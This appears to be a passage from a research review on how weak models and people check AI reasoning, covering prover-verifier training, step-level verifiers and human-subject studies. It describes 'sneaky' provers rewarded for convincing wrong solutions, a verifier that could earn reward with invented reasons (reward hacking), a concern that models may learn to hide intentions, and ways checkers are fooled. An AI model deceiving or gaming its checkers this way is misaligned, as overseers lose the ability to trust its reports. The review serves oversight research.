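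The larger model was more accurate than with correctness-only training, scoring 77.0% rather than 76.2% on a set of 500 competition problems and 14.8% rather than 11.6% on the harder 2024 AIME. Training a model to write for a weaker reader therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy. But the smaller model only had to continue the reasoning, not judge whether it was sound, and no sneaky prover tried to mislead it. Reasoning that is easy to continue can still contain errors that are hard to spot.

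### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having a second model write the justification, partly because pressure on a model's chain of thought might also train the model to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee tested their solver and translator with much smaller models, training both from Llama-2-7B and using a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier.

The original model answered 9.6% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and the solver answered 57.0% correctly after training. The translator's versions scored 56.9%, one problem fewer. Kim and Lee's version of the older method, in which a single prover solves and explains, scored 22.3%.

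This design almost guarantees that the tax disappears, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. On the test problems, 99.8% of translations did so, which meant the system was bound to be about as accurate as the solver. Kim and Lee had no human readers to test whether the translations are easier to check, but they observe that the translations became shorter and more structured.

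One of their examples shows why shorter may not be better. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. How many did it lend in total? After eight rounds, the faithful and sneaky translators gave these solutions:

| | Faithful translator | Sneaky translator |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 42 | 42 |
| Today | 3 × 42 = 126 | 3 × 42 = 126 |
| Answer | 168 | 126 |

The working is the same, except that the faithful translator has dropped the final step, 42 + 126 = 168, which the untrained translator had included. That step makes the difference between the right answer and the wrong one. A reader who knows what the question asks can add the numbers, but is then finishing the solution as well as checking it. This is only one example, so it is weak evidence about the average.

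The 22.3% figure is also a poor measure of the older method. Kim and Lee's prover achieved about a quarter of the solver's gain, while Kirchner's achieved half. Kim and Lee used different models, verifier loss and training algorithm from Kirchner, and they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They add that their single prover could not reason before writing its solution, which could be a main cause of the tax. A prover with a private scratchpad might do much better, even without a translator.

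More capable models can translate without special training. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite mathematical proofs as short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The same model then checked the modules one at a time. In one olympiad proof, the checker caught an invalid inference. An early lemma showed that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative, but a later step treated this as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign.

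On 200 AI-written competition proofs, this method found about 90% of the wrong steps. Reading the original proofs found about as many but raised more false alarms. On 100 research papers with errors that their authors later corrected, the modules helped the model find considerably more of the errors. The rewriting can depart from the original proof, so Barkallah and colleagues added a step that compares the two and repairs differences. These results are good evidence that format affects how well a model checks work. They don't show that a weak model can check a strong prover's work, because the same model did both the rewriting and the checking.

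### Beyond school arithmetic

Kirchner's experiment needed an answer key both to train the models and to score the human reviewers. With that key, one easy dataset is enough to show that training a model only for correctness can make its solutions harder to judge, and that having it write for a small model can prevent this. The experiment is much weaker evidence about people who check work beyond their own ability. Its reviewers could probably have solved most of the problems with a few more minutes, so the time limit made the task artificially hard. Extra time would not help a reader who doesn't know the chemistry needed to check an answer. The experiment also didn't test whether a prover that learns to write checkable arithmetic writes checkable arguments on other subjects.

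For code, tests can replace the answer key. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) took human-written Python programs and had GPT-4o-mini plant a subtle bug in half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, then had to decide whether a program was correct. In the most successful versions of the experiment, the verifier could question one or two copies of GPT-4o, whose goal was to get the program accepted whether or not it worked. After eight rounds of training, the verifiers in these versions were around 11% more accurate than one trained alone.

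Some of that advantage came from the training method, which kept only the runs in which the verifier's verdict was correct. The lone verifier started out rejecting most programs, and this selection strengthened that bias. Once Hammond and Adam-Day corrected for it, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the versions with provers changed little. They did not test whether the exchanges would help a human programmer find the bugs.

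Proofs are harder to check, because there may be no final number to compare and no test to run. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used expert scores instead. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learned to predict the score and list the faults. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the faults were real. By that model's ratings, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1.

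The verifier's marks then became the prover's reward. In the last two rounds of training, repeated automatic checks replaced the human marks entirely. At test time, the model ran a long search in which it wrote and checked many proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad this way, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts assessed these proofs, so the results do not depend on the verifier's own marks.

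Shao and colleagues show that a learned verifier can guide training even without reference answers, but they did not aim for a weak verifier. Their prover started as a copy of the verifier, and they did not give it a "sneaky" role in which it is rewarded for convincing errors. When Kirchner and colleagues used verifiers the same size as the provers, the provers became strong, but people found their solutions hard to judge. Shao and colleagues did not measure how easily people could check their prover's solutions.

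Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, built human checking into the reward. Their models answer questions about images and sometimes describe things that aren't there. Some of these errors are obvious, such as calling a cloudy sky clear, while others are elusive, such as calling a boat wooden when the picture hardly shows its material. Five volunteers judged each claim, and each had 20 seconds to do so. During training, the model received a larger penalty for a wrong answer if fewer of them had judged the claim correctly.

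Across three models, training on human difficulty raised accuracy on the elusive questions by 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points over training for accuracy alone. Overall accuracy also rose slightly, so making the models easier to check did not make them less accurate. Pang and colleagues then showed ten people false sentences from three versions of one model, without saying which version had written them. The participants caught 70% of the errors from the untrained version and fewer from the version trained only for accuracy. They caught the most errors, and took the least time, with the version trained on human difficulty. Because all the sentences were false, the test doesn't show whether people also became better at accepting true ones.

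## Measurements of small models checking finished reasoning

Once a model is in use, there is no answer key, so the checker works from only the question and the written reasoning. It typically splits the reasoning into steps, scores each step and combines the scores into a verdict. The system then accepts the answer, has the model try again or passes the question to a person.

### From step scores to a decision

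The splitting of reasoning into steps is usually crude. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) cuts a solution at its blank lines, merges the pieces into at most 30 steps and numbers them. A judge model then picks the earliest step that contains an error, or answers that no step does. The method asks the judge twice, with the options in opposite orders, to guard against bias toward the first option.

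Other checkers score each step from 0 to 1, and there are several ways to combine the scores. Suppose a checker gives Shawna's 3 × 5 in the age problem a score of 0.30 and the next step, 15 × 5 = 75, a score of 0.90. Suppose it also gives 0.96 to every step of a correct 20-step solution to another problem.

| Way of combining | Fluent error, 75 | Correct 20-step solution |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.96 |
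| Average | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Last step only | 0.90 | 0.96 |

If the system accepts anything above 0.5, the average and the last step's score both accept the fluent error, while the product rejects the correct solution just because it is long. Only the lowest score gives the right result for both. The choice seems to matter less in practice. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested all four and found marginal differences, with the lowest score slightly ahead.

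When a solution's score is the lowest score among its steps, one false alarm is enough to reject the whole solution. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of good steps, and these mistakes are independent, it rejects about a third of correct 20-step solutions (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). It would reject about 10% of correct five-step solutions and 64% of correct 50-step ones. To reject only 5% of correct 20-step solutions, it could wrongly flag only about one good step in 400. A lower cut-off would reduce false alarms but let more bad steps through.

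A cut-off also works only if good and bad work get clearly different scores. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) covers 36 computer tasks that an AI agent had attempted five times each, with some successes and some failures. When GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored the attempts, the median gap was only 0.049, and the gap was below 0.02 in 14 tasks.

Balcan and colleagues argue that rejecting good reasoning often does little harm, because the system can ask the model to try again. This is true if the model sometimes gets the question right. But if the model always gets a particular question wrong and the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers, allowing up to five attempts raises the chance of accepting a wrong answer from 20% to 67%. A system that retries until something passes will eventually accept wrong answers to the questions the model can't solve. It is safer to allow only a few retries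 and then pass the question to a person.

### Judging the answer or the steps

*ScalePRM* (2025) trains three types of verifier. An outcome verifier reads a solution and judges only whether the final answer is correct. A step-level verifier also judges each step. The third type does the same but writes out its reasons before each judgment.

*Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models* (2025) traces step-level checking of model solutions to Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a step-level verifier on a larger set of human labels, and it judged reasoning better than outcome verifiers did. For a while, many researchers assumed that more detailed checking was better.

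Lightman's evidence came from mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues trained four kinds of verifier under the same conditions and tested them in 14 subjects. Two judged whole solutions and two judged individual steps. In each pair, one only gave scores and the other wrote a critique before scoring. The main test was whether a verifier could pick a correct solution from several candidates.

Among the verifiers that only gave scores, the step-level one again did better in mathematics, but its advantage disappeared across the 14 subjects. The most reliable verifier wrote a critique and then gave a single verdict on the answer, while the one that wrote a critique of each step did worst.

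Lee and colleagues blame this partly on length. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a step-level verifier's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome verifier's error stays within a fixed limit. In their tests, both step-level verifiers got worse at judging longer solutions. The training data was also a problem. Because human experts are expensive, a model had labelled the steps outside mathematics, and it made mistakes. The researchers also discarded any critique that disagreed with the labels, which removed many of the long examples the step-level verifier needed.

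In ProcessBench, a standard test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. Step-level verifiers, which are usually trained on data that treats everything after the first error as wrong, did particularly badly on these solutions. The larger verifiers did even worse than the smaller ones.

Rejecting such a solution is a mistake if the reader needs only the number, but it gives a useful warning to a reader who plans to reuse the method. A solution's steps and its final answer quite often differ in correctness. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines 1,000 solutions by a small model and finds that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct.

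Lee and colleagues tested whether outcome verifiers use the reasoning or just recognise familiar answers. When they replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the verifiers' performance dropped sharply, so the verifiers had been using the reasoning.

Writing critiques made verification slower. The verifiers that only gave scores took about 0.0005 seconds per solution. The best verifier, which wrote ten critiques of each solution and averaged its verdicts, took about 0.057 seconds, more than a hundred times as long. That is still very little time for one answer, but it matters to a company that checks millions.

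### Weak checkers miss errors

On hard problems, weak checkers accept too much flawed reasoning. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or an unjustified claim, and by this strict standard 42% of the steps were wrong.

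The researchers then tested 29 verifiers. Their main measure is the harmonic mean of the percentage of correct steps that a verifier accepts and the percentage of wrong steps that it catches. A verifier that accepts everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 50. GPT-5 scored 85.8, GPT-5-mini 78.7, GPT-4.1 24.7, and Llama-3.3-70B 18.4. The low scorers accepted nearly every step, right or wrong.

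A checker that does well on easier problems can do much worse on harder ones, which matters to anyone choosing a checker by its benchmark results. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised step-level verifier, scored 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the olympiad problems. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a small checker with 20 billion parameters, scored 70.9, far ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, by reasoning at length before each verdict. At its lowest reasoning setting it scored 59.7, and combining up to 16 of these quicker judgements by majority vote hardly helped. Pandit and colleagues suggest that careful checking has to go through the steps in order, so several quick judgements cannot replace one long check. Repetition may work better for other tasks, since *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports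 gains from repeated evaluation, finer scores and separate criteria when choosing between long agent runs.

The wording of the request also affects how well a model finds errors. Pandit and colleagues asked models for the first error directly, and separately asked for a verdict on every step, from which they worked out the first error. The step-by-step request raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered that of Seed-OSS-36B, a smaller open model, from 45.2 to 33.6. Seed-OSS-36B tended to accept claims that were only partly supported. In one case, Gemini showed that an equation held at a single point, then treated it as true everywhere. A human marker caught the error, but Seed-OSS-36B passed the step without comment.

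Better verifiers were generally also better at solving hard problems, so a checker may need a certain amount of skill to find errors at all, though not necessarily as much as the solver. When GPT-5, Gemini and Claude each checked their own solutions, they usually judged a larger share of the steps accurately than they had originally got right.

### Transfer utility

A checker's success also depends on the reasoning it reads. Roytburg and colleagues measured the usefulness of reasoning by having weak models finish the reasoning of 12 stronger ones, and they call this measure transfer utility. They used 84,396 chains of thought, one from each of the 12 models on each of 7,033 problems from MATH (competition mathematics), LSAT (law-school logic puzzles) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

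Using problems that the strong models had solved, the researchers lengthened the opening by three sentences at a time and let the weak model write up to 1,024 tokens to finish. Let μ(x) be the weak models' accuracy after seeing the first x% of the reasoning, and let X be the set of depths 2%, 4%, and so on up to 100%. Transfer utility is the average accuracy over all these depths:

TU = (1/|X|) Σ μ(x), summed over every x in X

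Transfer utility is about 0.4 if the weak models always fail until they have seen 60% of the reasoning and always succeed after that. On the MATH problems, it ranged from 0.34 for Magistral Small to 0.60 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The models ranked in much the same order when Roytburg and colleagues left out every opening that already contained the right answer, so the ranking does not seem to depend much on models giving the answer away early. Length does not explain why more accurate models tended to score lower. Longer reasoning tended to have higher transfer utility, but the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility shrank only from −0.39 to −0.37 after the researchers allowed for length.

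Checking someone's reasoning is a different task from continuing it, so the researchers tested it separately. Three weak models read complete chains of thought and labeled each one as fully correct or not. Some faulty chains contained natural errors, on problems that most of the strong models had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the others by planting a mistake in a correct chain and carrying it through to the answer. The table gives each checker's average success rate on correct and faulty reasoning, with planted errors first and natural errors second. Guessing would give 50%.

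| Checker | MATH | LSAT | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 87% / 79% | 65% / 83% | 57% / 54% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 85% / 70% | 65% / 81% | 54% / 51% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% / 50% | 56% / 58% | 52% / 52% |

Phi-3-Mini could solve only 21% of the MATH problems by itself, so its results as a checker show that a weak model can usefully check mathematics it can't do. This doesn't hold when the model is too weak, as with Llama-3.2-1B, or when checking requires knowledge the model doesn't have, as in graduate-level science.

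On MATH, transfer utility was a good predictor of Phi-3-Mini's performance as a checker. It correlated with precision, the share of flagged solutions that were wrong, at 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. Phi-3-Mini caught 73% of the natural errors in Kimi K2 Thinking's reasoning but only 35% of those in gpt-oss-120b's. Of those two models, gpt-oss-120b was more accurate but had much lower transfer utility.

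The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On the logic puzzles with planted errors, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. In science, it predicted nothing once the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that a small model cannot work out a missing scientific fact from the reasoning, even when the steps follow clearly.

Roytburg and colleagues describe the MATH result as holding for all three checkers, but their tables contain an exception. For Llama-3.2-1B on planted errors, overall performance fell as transfer utility rose, with a correlation of −0.61. That model did worse than chance on those errors, so it may not be a meaningful test. The correlations are also based on only about 11 reasoning models, which differ in many other ways. These correlations don't show that training a model for higher transfer utility would make its errors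 easier to catch.

Existing step-level verifiers would not provide that training signal on their own. When Roytburg and colleagues used one to score the same reasoning, its scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility (a correlation of 0.02). A verifier can give a high score to reasoning that a weaker model would struggle to use.

### Error verifiability

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of the justification more directly. Its measure, error verifiability, is how well a justification helps a reader tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A rater first judges an answer without the justification. Separately, a rater judges the same answer with it. The researchers sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the judgement without the justification was right. For each group, they calculate how often raters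 judged correctly with the justification, then average the four rates.

Weighting the four groups equally matters because most answers from a good model are right. A rater that accepts every answer from a 90% accurate model would be right 90% of the time, but it would score 0%, 0%, 100% and 100% in the four groups, an average of 50%. The table shows the results for two models on school arithmetic, averaged over three small commercial models that acted as raters.

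| Group | Tulu3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer wrong, rater fooled without the justification | 51% | 7% |
| Answer wrong, rater caught it without the justification | 77% | 26% |
| Answer right, rater rejected it without the justification | 90% | 95% |
| Answer right, rater accepted it without the justification | 98% | 99% |
| **Error verifiability (average)** | **79%** | **57%** |

DeepSeek-V3 answered 96% of the questions correctly and Tulu 88%, but raters who read DeepSeek's justifications accepted most of its wrong answers, including most of those they would otherwise have caught. Across seven models and five sets of questions, Zhu and colleagues similarly found that the more accurate models usually had lower error verifiability.

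The evidence for this result is limited. Each set had only 200 questions, so DeepSeek's two low figures are based on about eight wrong answers. The questions that a strong model gets wrong are also likely to be harder, and raters might miss those errors however the model explained them. There were also exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which had 90% accuracy on competition mathematics and the highest error verifiability of the seven models on that set. Zhu and colleagues present the comparison as one of scale, but one of their four "frontier" models, Qwen3, has only 8 billion parameters.

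They also followed two small models through post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They concluded that post-training does not consistently improve error verifiability, although in their tables the measure rose between the raw model and the finished assistant in all eight comparisons, by 5 to 13 percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement came from right answers. Among wrong answers that raters had caught without a justification, the share caught with the justification fell in all eight comparisons, in one case from 91% to 82%. Post-training therefore made right answers easier to recognise, but it seems to have made some wrong answers more convincing.

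#### The student study

Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 university students, all of whom had passed a screening test, to see whether model raters behave like people. Each student judged answers to eight competition problems without justifications and answers to eight others with the model's justifications. They had up to four minutes per problem and could not use scratch paper or a calculator. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them.

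With eight judgements per student in each condition, that difference comes to about four judgements out of 152. This is far too small to show that justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. The students were good enough at mathematics to check most of the answers themselves, so they had little to gain from justifications. When the model raters had to answer immediately, they scored 55.0% without justifications and 84.8% with them. When they could reason first, they scored 85.0% without justifications. Justifications seem to be most useful to readers who can't or won't work through the problem.

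Based on this study, the researchers let the model raters reason before judging an answer alone but not before judging one with a justification, because these settings agreed best with the students. Agreement was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With these settings, the two judgements differ both in whether the rater is given a justification and in whether it can reason first. When a rater catches an error without the justification but misses it with one, the lack of reasoning may be part of the reason.

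#### Two ways of rewriting that helped

Zhu and colleagues then had a model rewrite justifications without changing the answers. Numbering the steps, using more formal language and cutting repetition all lowered error verifiability on school arithmetic. Adding expressions of doubt to the lowest-confidence answers did no better than adding them to every answer, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether their answers were correct.

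The method that worked for mathematics is called reflect-and-rephrase. A model compares the solution with several other attempts at the same problem, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the justification to point out the doubtful steps. In the age problem, if other attempts gave Shawna's age as 9, the model might rewrite the solution that gave 75 to warn that the 5 in 3 × 5 could be wrong. Across three small models and two sets of mathematics problems, this method raised error verifiability by 2 to 8 percentage points.

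The method did not reliably help with factual questions, and for one model it made things worse. Several attempts by the same model can repeat the same false belief, so their agreement is weak evidence. For these questions, Zhu and colleagues used oracle-rephrase, in which one model lists the claims in the justification and a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) judges each one. The rewritten justification has a visible note wherever a claim is false or impossible to verify. This raised error verifiability by 3 to 9 points on two sets of factual questions.

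Both methods give the reader new information as well as clearer wording. This limits what oracle-rephrase shows, because its readers rely partly on the stronger model's verdicts. Someone with access to that model could ask it whether the answer is right, or have it answer the question itself.

### Bias and second opinions

A model may be too lenient when checking its own work, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In the olympiad tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. Both models were worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may just have been harder to spot. The gap in accepting correct steps looks more like bias, although Gemini's own style of proof may have been easier for it to follow.

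Using a different model as the checker avoids the most obvious form of this bias, and adding a second checker can help further if the two make different mistakes. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and two checkers each accept 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. One checker alone would accept 760 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted answers would be right. If the checkers' mistakes are independent and the system requires both to accept, it accepts 722 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which raises that share to 99%. However, it also rejects 78 right answers instead of 40. If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it adds nothing. Models trained on similar data probably share some mistakes but not all, so a developer would need to measure how often both accept the same wrong answer.

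Even two very different models can share a false belief or lack the same fact. The "oracle" in Zhu's experiment was also a model, so it could be wrong about a claim. If a model recommends a supplier because the supplier always delivers on time, another model can judge whether punctuality is a good reason to choose it, but someone still has to check the delivery records.

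## Experiments on people who read the reasoning

Researchers have also tested how well people check model answers. In a typical experiment, participants see a question, a model's answer and a justification, then decide whether to accept the answer. The researchers know which answers are right, so they can measure how often participants accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If a justification raises both rates by the same amount, it has made participants more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

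To test whether reading the reasoning helps, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees only the answer. Three studies from 2026 have one, and their results conflict.

### With and without the reasoning

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three. 559 adults in the United States each solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT law-school test, with help from a chatbot that got exactly five of them right. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw its full reasoning and then had to press a button to see the answer. The last group saw a summary of the reasoning together with the answer.

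| | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

Summaries raised trust but did not help people solve more problems. Full reasoning also raised trust, and the people who read it solved fewer problems. However, that group saw output from a different model. GPT-5 supplied the answers and summaries for the other two groups, but its full reasoning is hidden, so the researchers used OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b instead. They chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but the models may still differ in how they write and in the kinds of mistakes they make. Unlike the other groups, people in the full-reasoning group could also move on without ever seeing the answer. Neither difference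 affects the comparison between summaries and answers alone.

Fernandes and colleagues scored participants' own solutions across all ten problems combined, so the scores don't show whether the full-reasoning group lost points by following the chatbot's wrong answers or by ignoring its right ones.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured acceptance directly. They gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology that few of them were likely to solve. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw either the answer alone or the answer with the full reasoning, a summary, a one-sided explanation or a two-sided explanation. A second model wrote the one-sided and two-sided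 explanations afterwards. The one-sided explanation gave arguments only for the answer being right, and the two-sided explanation gave arguments for and against it.

| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
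| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning and one-sided explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, and only two-sided explanations helped them tell which were right. The table supports this less strongly than the abstract suggests. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the increase was larger for right ones. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People who read the full reasoning judged answers as accurately overall as people who read two-sided explanations.

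Readers who saw the two-sided explanation accepted wrong answers least often, at a rate about 7 points below that of readers who saw the answer alone. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap is about seven judgements and could easily be chance. Readers of the two-sided explanation were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. If they kept the same acceptance rates with a model that was right 90% of the time, about 93% of the answers they accepted would be right, and they would reject about a third of the right answers.

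The best evidence for showing people a justification comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They split 80 university students into four equal groups and gave them ten LSAT problems, six of which ChatGPT-5 had answered correctly. All four groups saw the model's answers. One group also saw the model's explanations, another saw explanations based on a commercial study guide, and a third saw the probability the model gave to each option.

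| What students saw | Solved correctly | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Study-guide explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The model's explanations helped students use its right answers and overturn its wrong ones. Students who read the explanations corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers, still less than half, compared with 22 of 80 for those who saw only the answer. They were also the only group to beat the model's own score of 60%. The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, which suggests a copying mistake, but the gain in accuracy is large even for groups of 20.

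The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a grid. In one experiment, 27 students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation (written for some puzzles, a heat map for others). Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and stayed at 49% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. In a separate experiment with 100 people, those who read the model's explanations corrected 16% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

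### The flaws that readers miss

Acceptance rates don't show which mistakes people notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted specific flaws in a model's reasoning about moral questions. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short description, the model's reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The workers then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

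| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions but missed about 60% of omissions. This makes sense, because contradictions are visible in the text, while readers can notice an omission only by thinking of what should have been there. For example, a case for a supplier might leave out the supplier's late deliveries. Omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six models had produced without any planted errors. Models that tried to find the planted flaws were also much worse at catching omissions, so adding a model checker may not catch what people miss.

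Confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 40%, but did not change how much readers trusted the model or agreed with it. Trust and agreement were strongly correlated (0.82). People who agreed with the verdict were somewhat less likely to report an error, but the study cannot show which came first. Agreement may make readers less careful, or finding an error may make them disagree. Moral questions also have no answer key, so some of the 15.5% who reported an error in sound reasoning may have disliked its conclusion.

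In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's expressed confidence affects whether people accept its answers to factual questions. Their 68 participants each checked six claims with a model's help. The model's reasoning was either sound or flawed, and it ended with a sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% when the added sentence expressed confidence and 84% when it expressed doubt. Whether the sentence expressed confidence or doubt therefore affected acceptance at least as much as whether the reasoning was sound.

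The 86% may not reflect over-reliance, because flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. Sun and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning puts Miami in California but also on the Atlantic, and reaches the correct answer, no. Someone who accepts that answer is right about Miami. The experiment shows that flawed reasoning lowers trust in an answer, but it doesn't show that readers can use the reasoning to catch a wrong one. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or on request made no significant difference, though each version had only 22 or 23 people.

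### Interactive displays and preferred formats

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) changed how reasoning was displayed but kept its content the same. They gave 125 undergraduates ten worked solutions each, all to school arithmetic problems, with no time limit. The students judged whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, named the faulty step. One group read plain text. The others used interactive displays that showed the working as highlighted steps, as lines of simple code or as a diagram. All three displays kept the question in view, listed its main facts and gave each quantity its own colour.

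| Display | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The colours could help readers notice the fluent error in the age problem. If the display gave the father's 5 the same colour in the question and in the working, a reader could see that it was used to calculate Shawna's age.

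A serious weakness of the study is that nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. The displays may have improved scores partly by making students more suspicious. They probably also helped students find errors, because they helped more with locating the faulty step, which is harder to do by luck. But each student saw only one correct solution, which is too few to show whether the displays also made people reject good work. Zhou and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, so at least some of their significance tests need checking. The study also had no answer-only group.

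A comparison of six written formats seems to support the opposite conclusion. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people look for planted errors in reasoning by GPT-5. Participants reading a plain chain of thought found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of correct solutions. They did worse on both measures (57.1% and 19.2%) with a format that states a plan and then carries it out. With a format that splits the problem into smaller questions, they located errors nearly as often as with a plain chain of thought (90.5%) but raised the most false alarms (20.8%).

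Participants' preferences did not match these results. The planned format got the most votes overall, 26% to plain reasoning's 22%. Participants most often chose the smaller-questions format as best for locating errors and for critical evaluation, even though it led them to report the most errors that weren't there.

The difference in false alarms is based on very few judgements. The percentages are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 for plain reasoning and 5 in 24 for the smaller-questions format. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without, so they could find a mistake in one version by comparing it with a correct one. Someone who sees only one answer in ordinary use can't make that comparison.

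Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning steps the same and displayed them in ways that helped readers compare them with the question. Lim and colleagues changed the reasoning itself, and a plan adds text that the reader also has to check. The two sets of results therefore do not necessarily contradict each other, and a structured layout may help only if it makes a specific comparison easier.

Studies that rely on users' opinions can't settle this. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) split reasoning into self-contained steps and linked the steps that depended on each other. Users rated this version more useful and easier to use than an ordinary chain of thought, but Lim's participants also preferred formats that did not help them most. *When the Chain Breaks* presents a display that marks suspect steps in long reasoning. Sixteen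 people rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the test had no comparison group. On average, the display caught 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of the sentences it marked were real errors, so a reader would spend much of the time dismissing false alarms.

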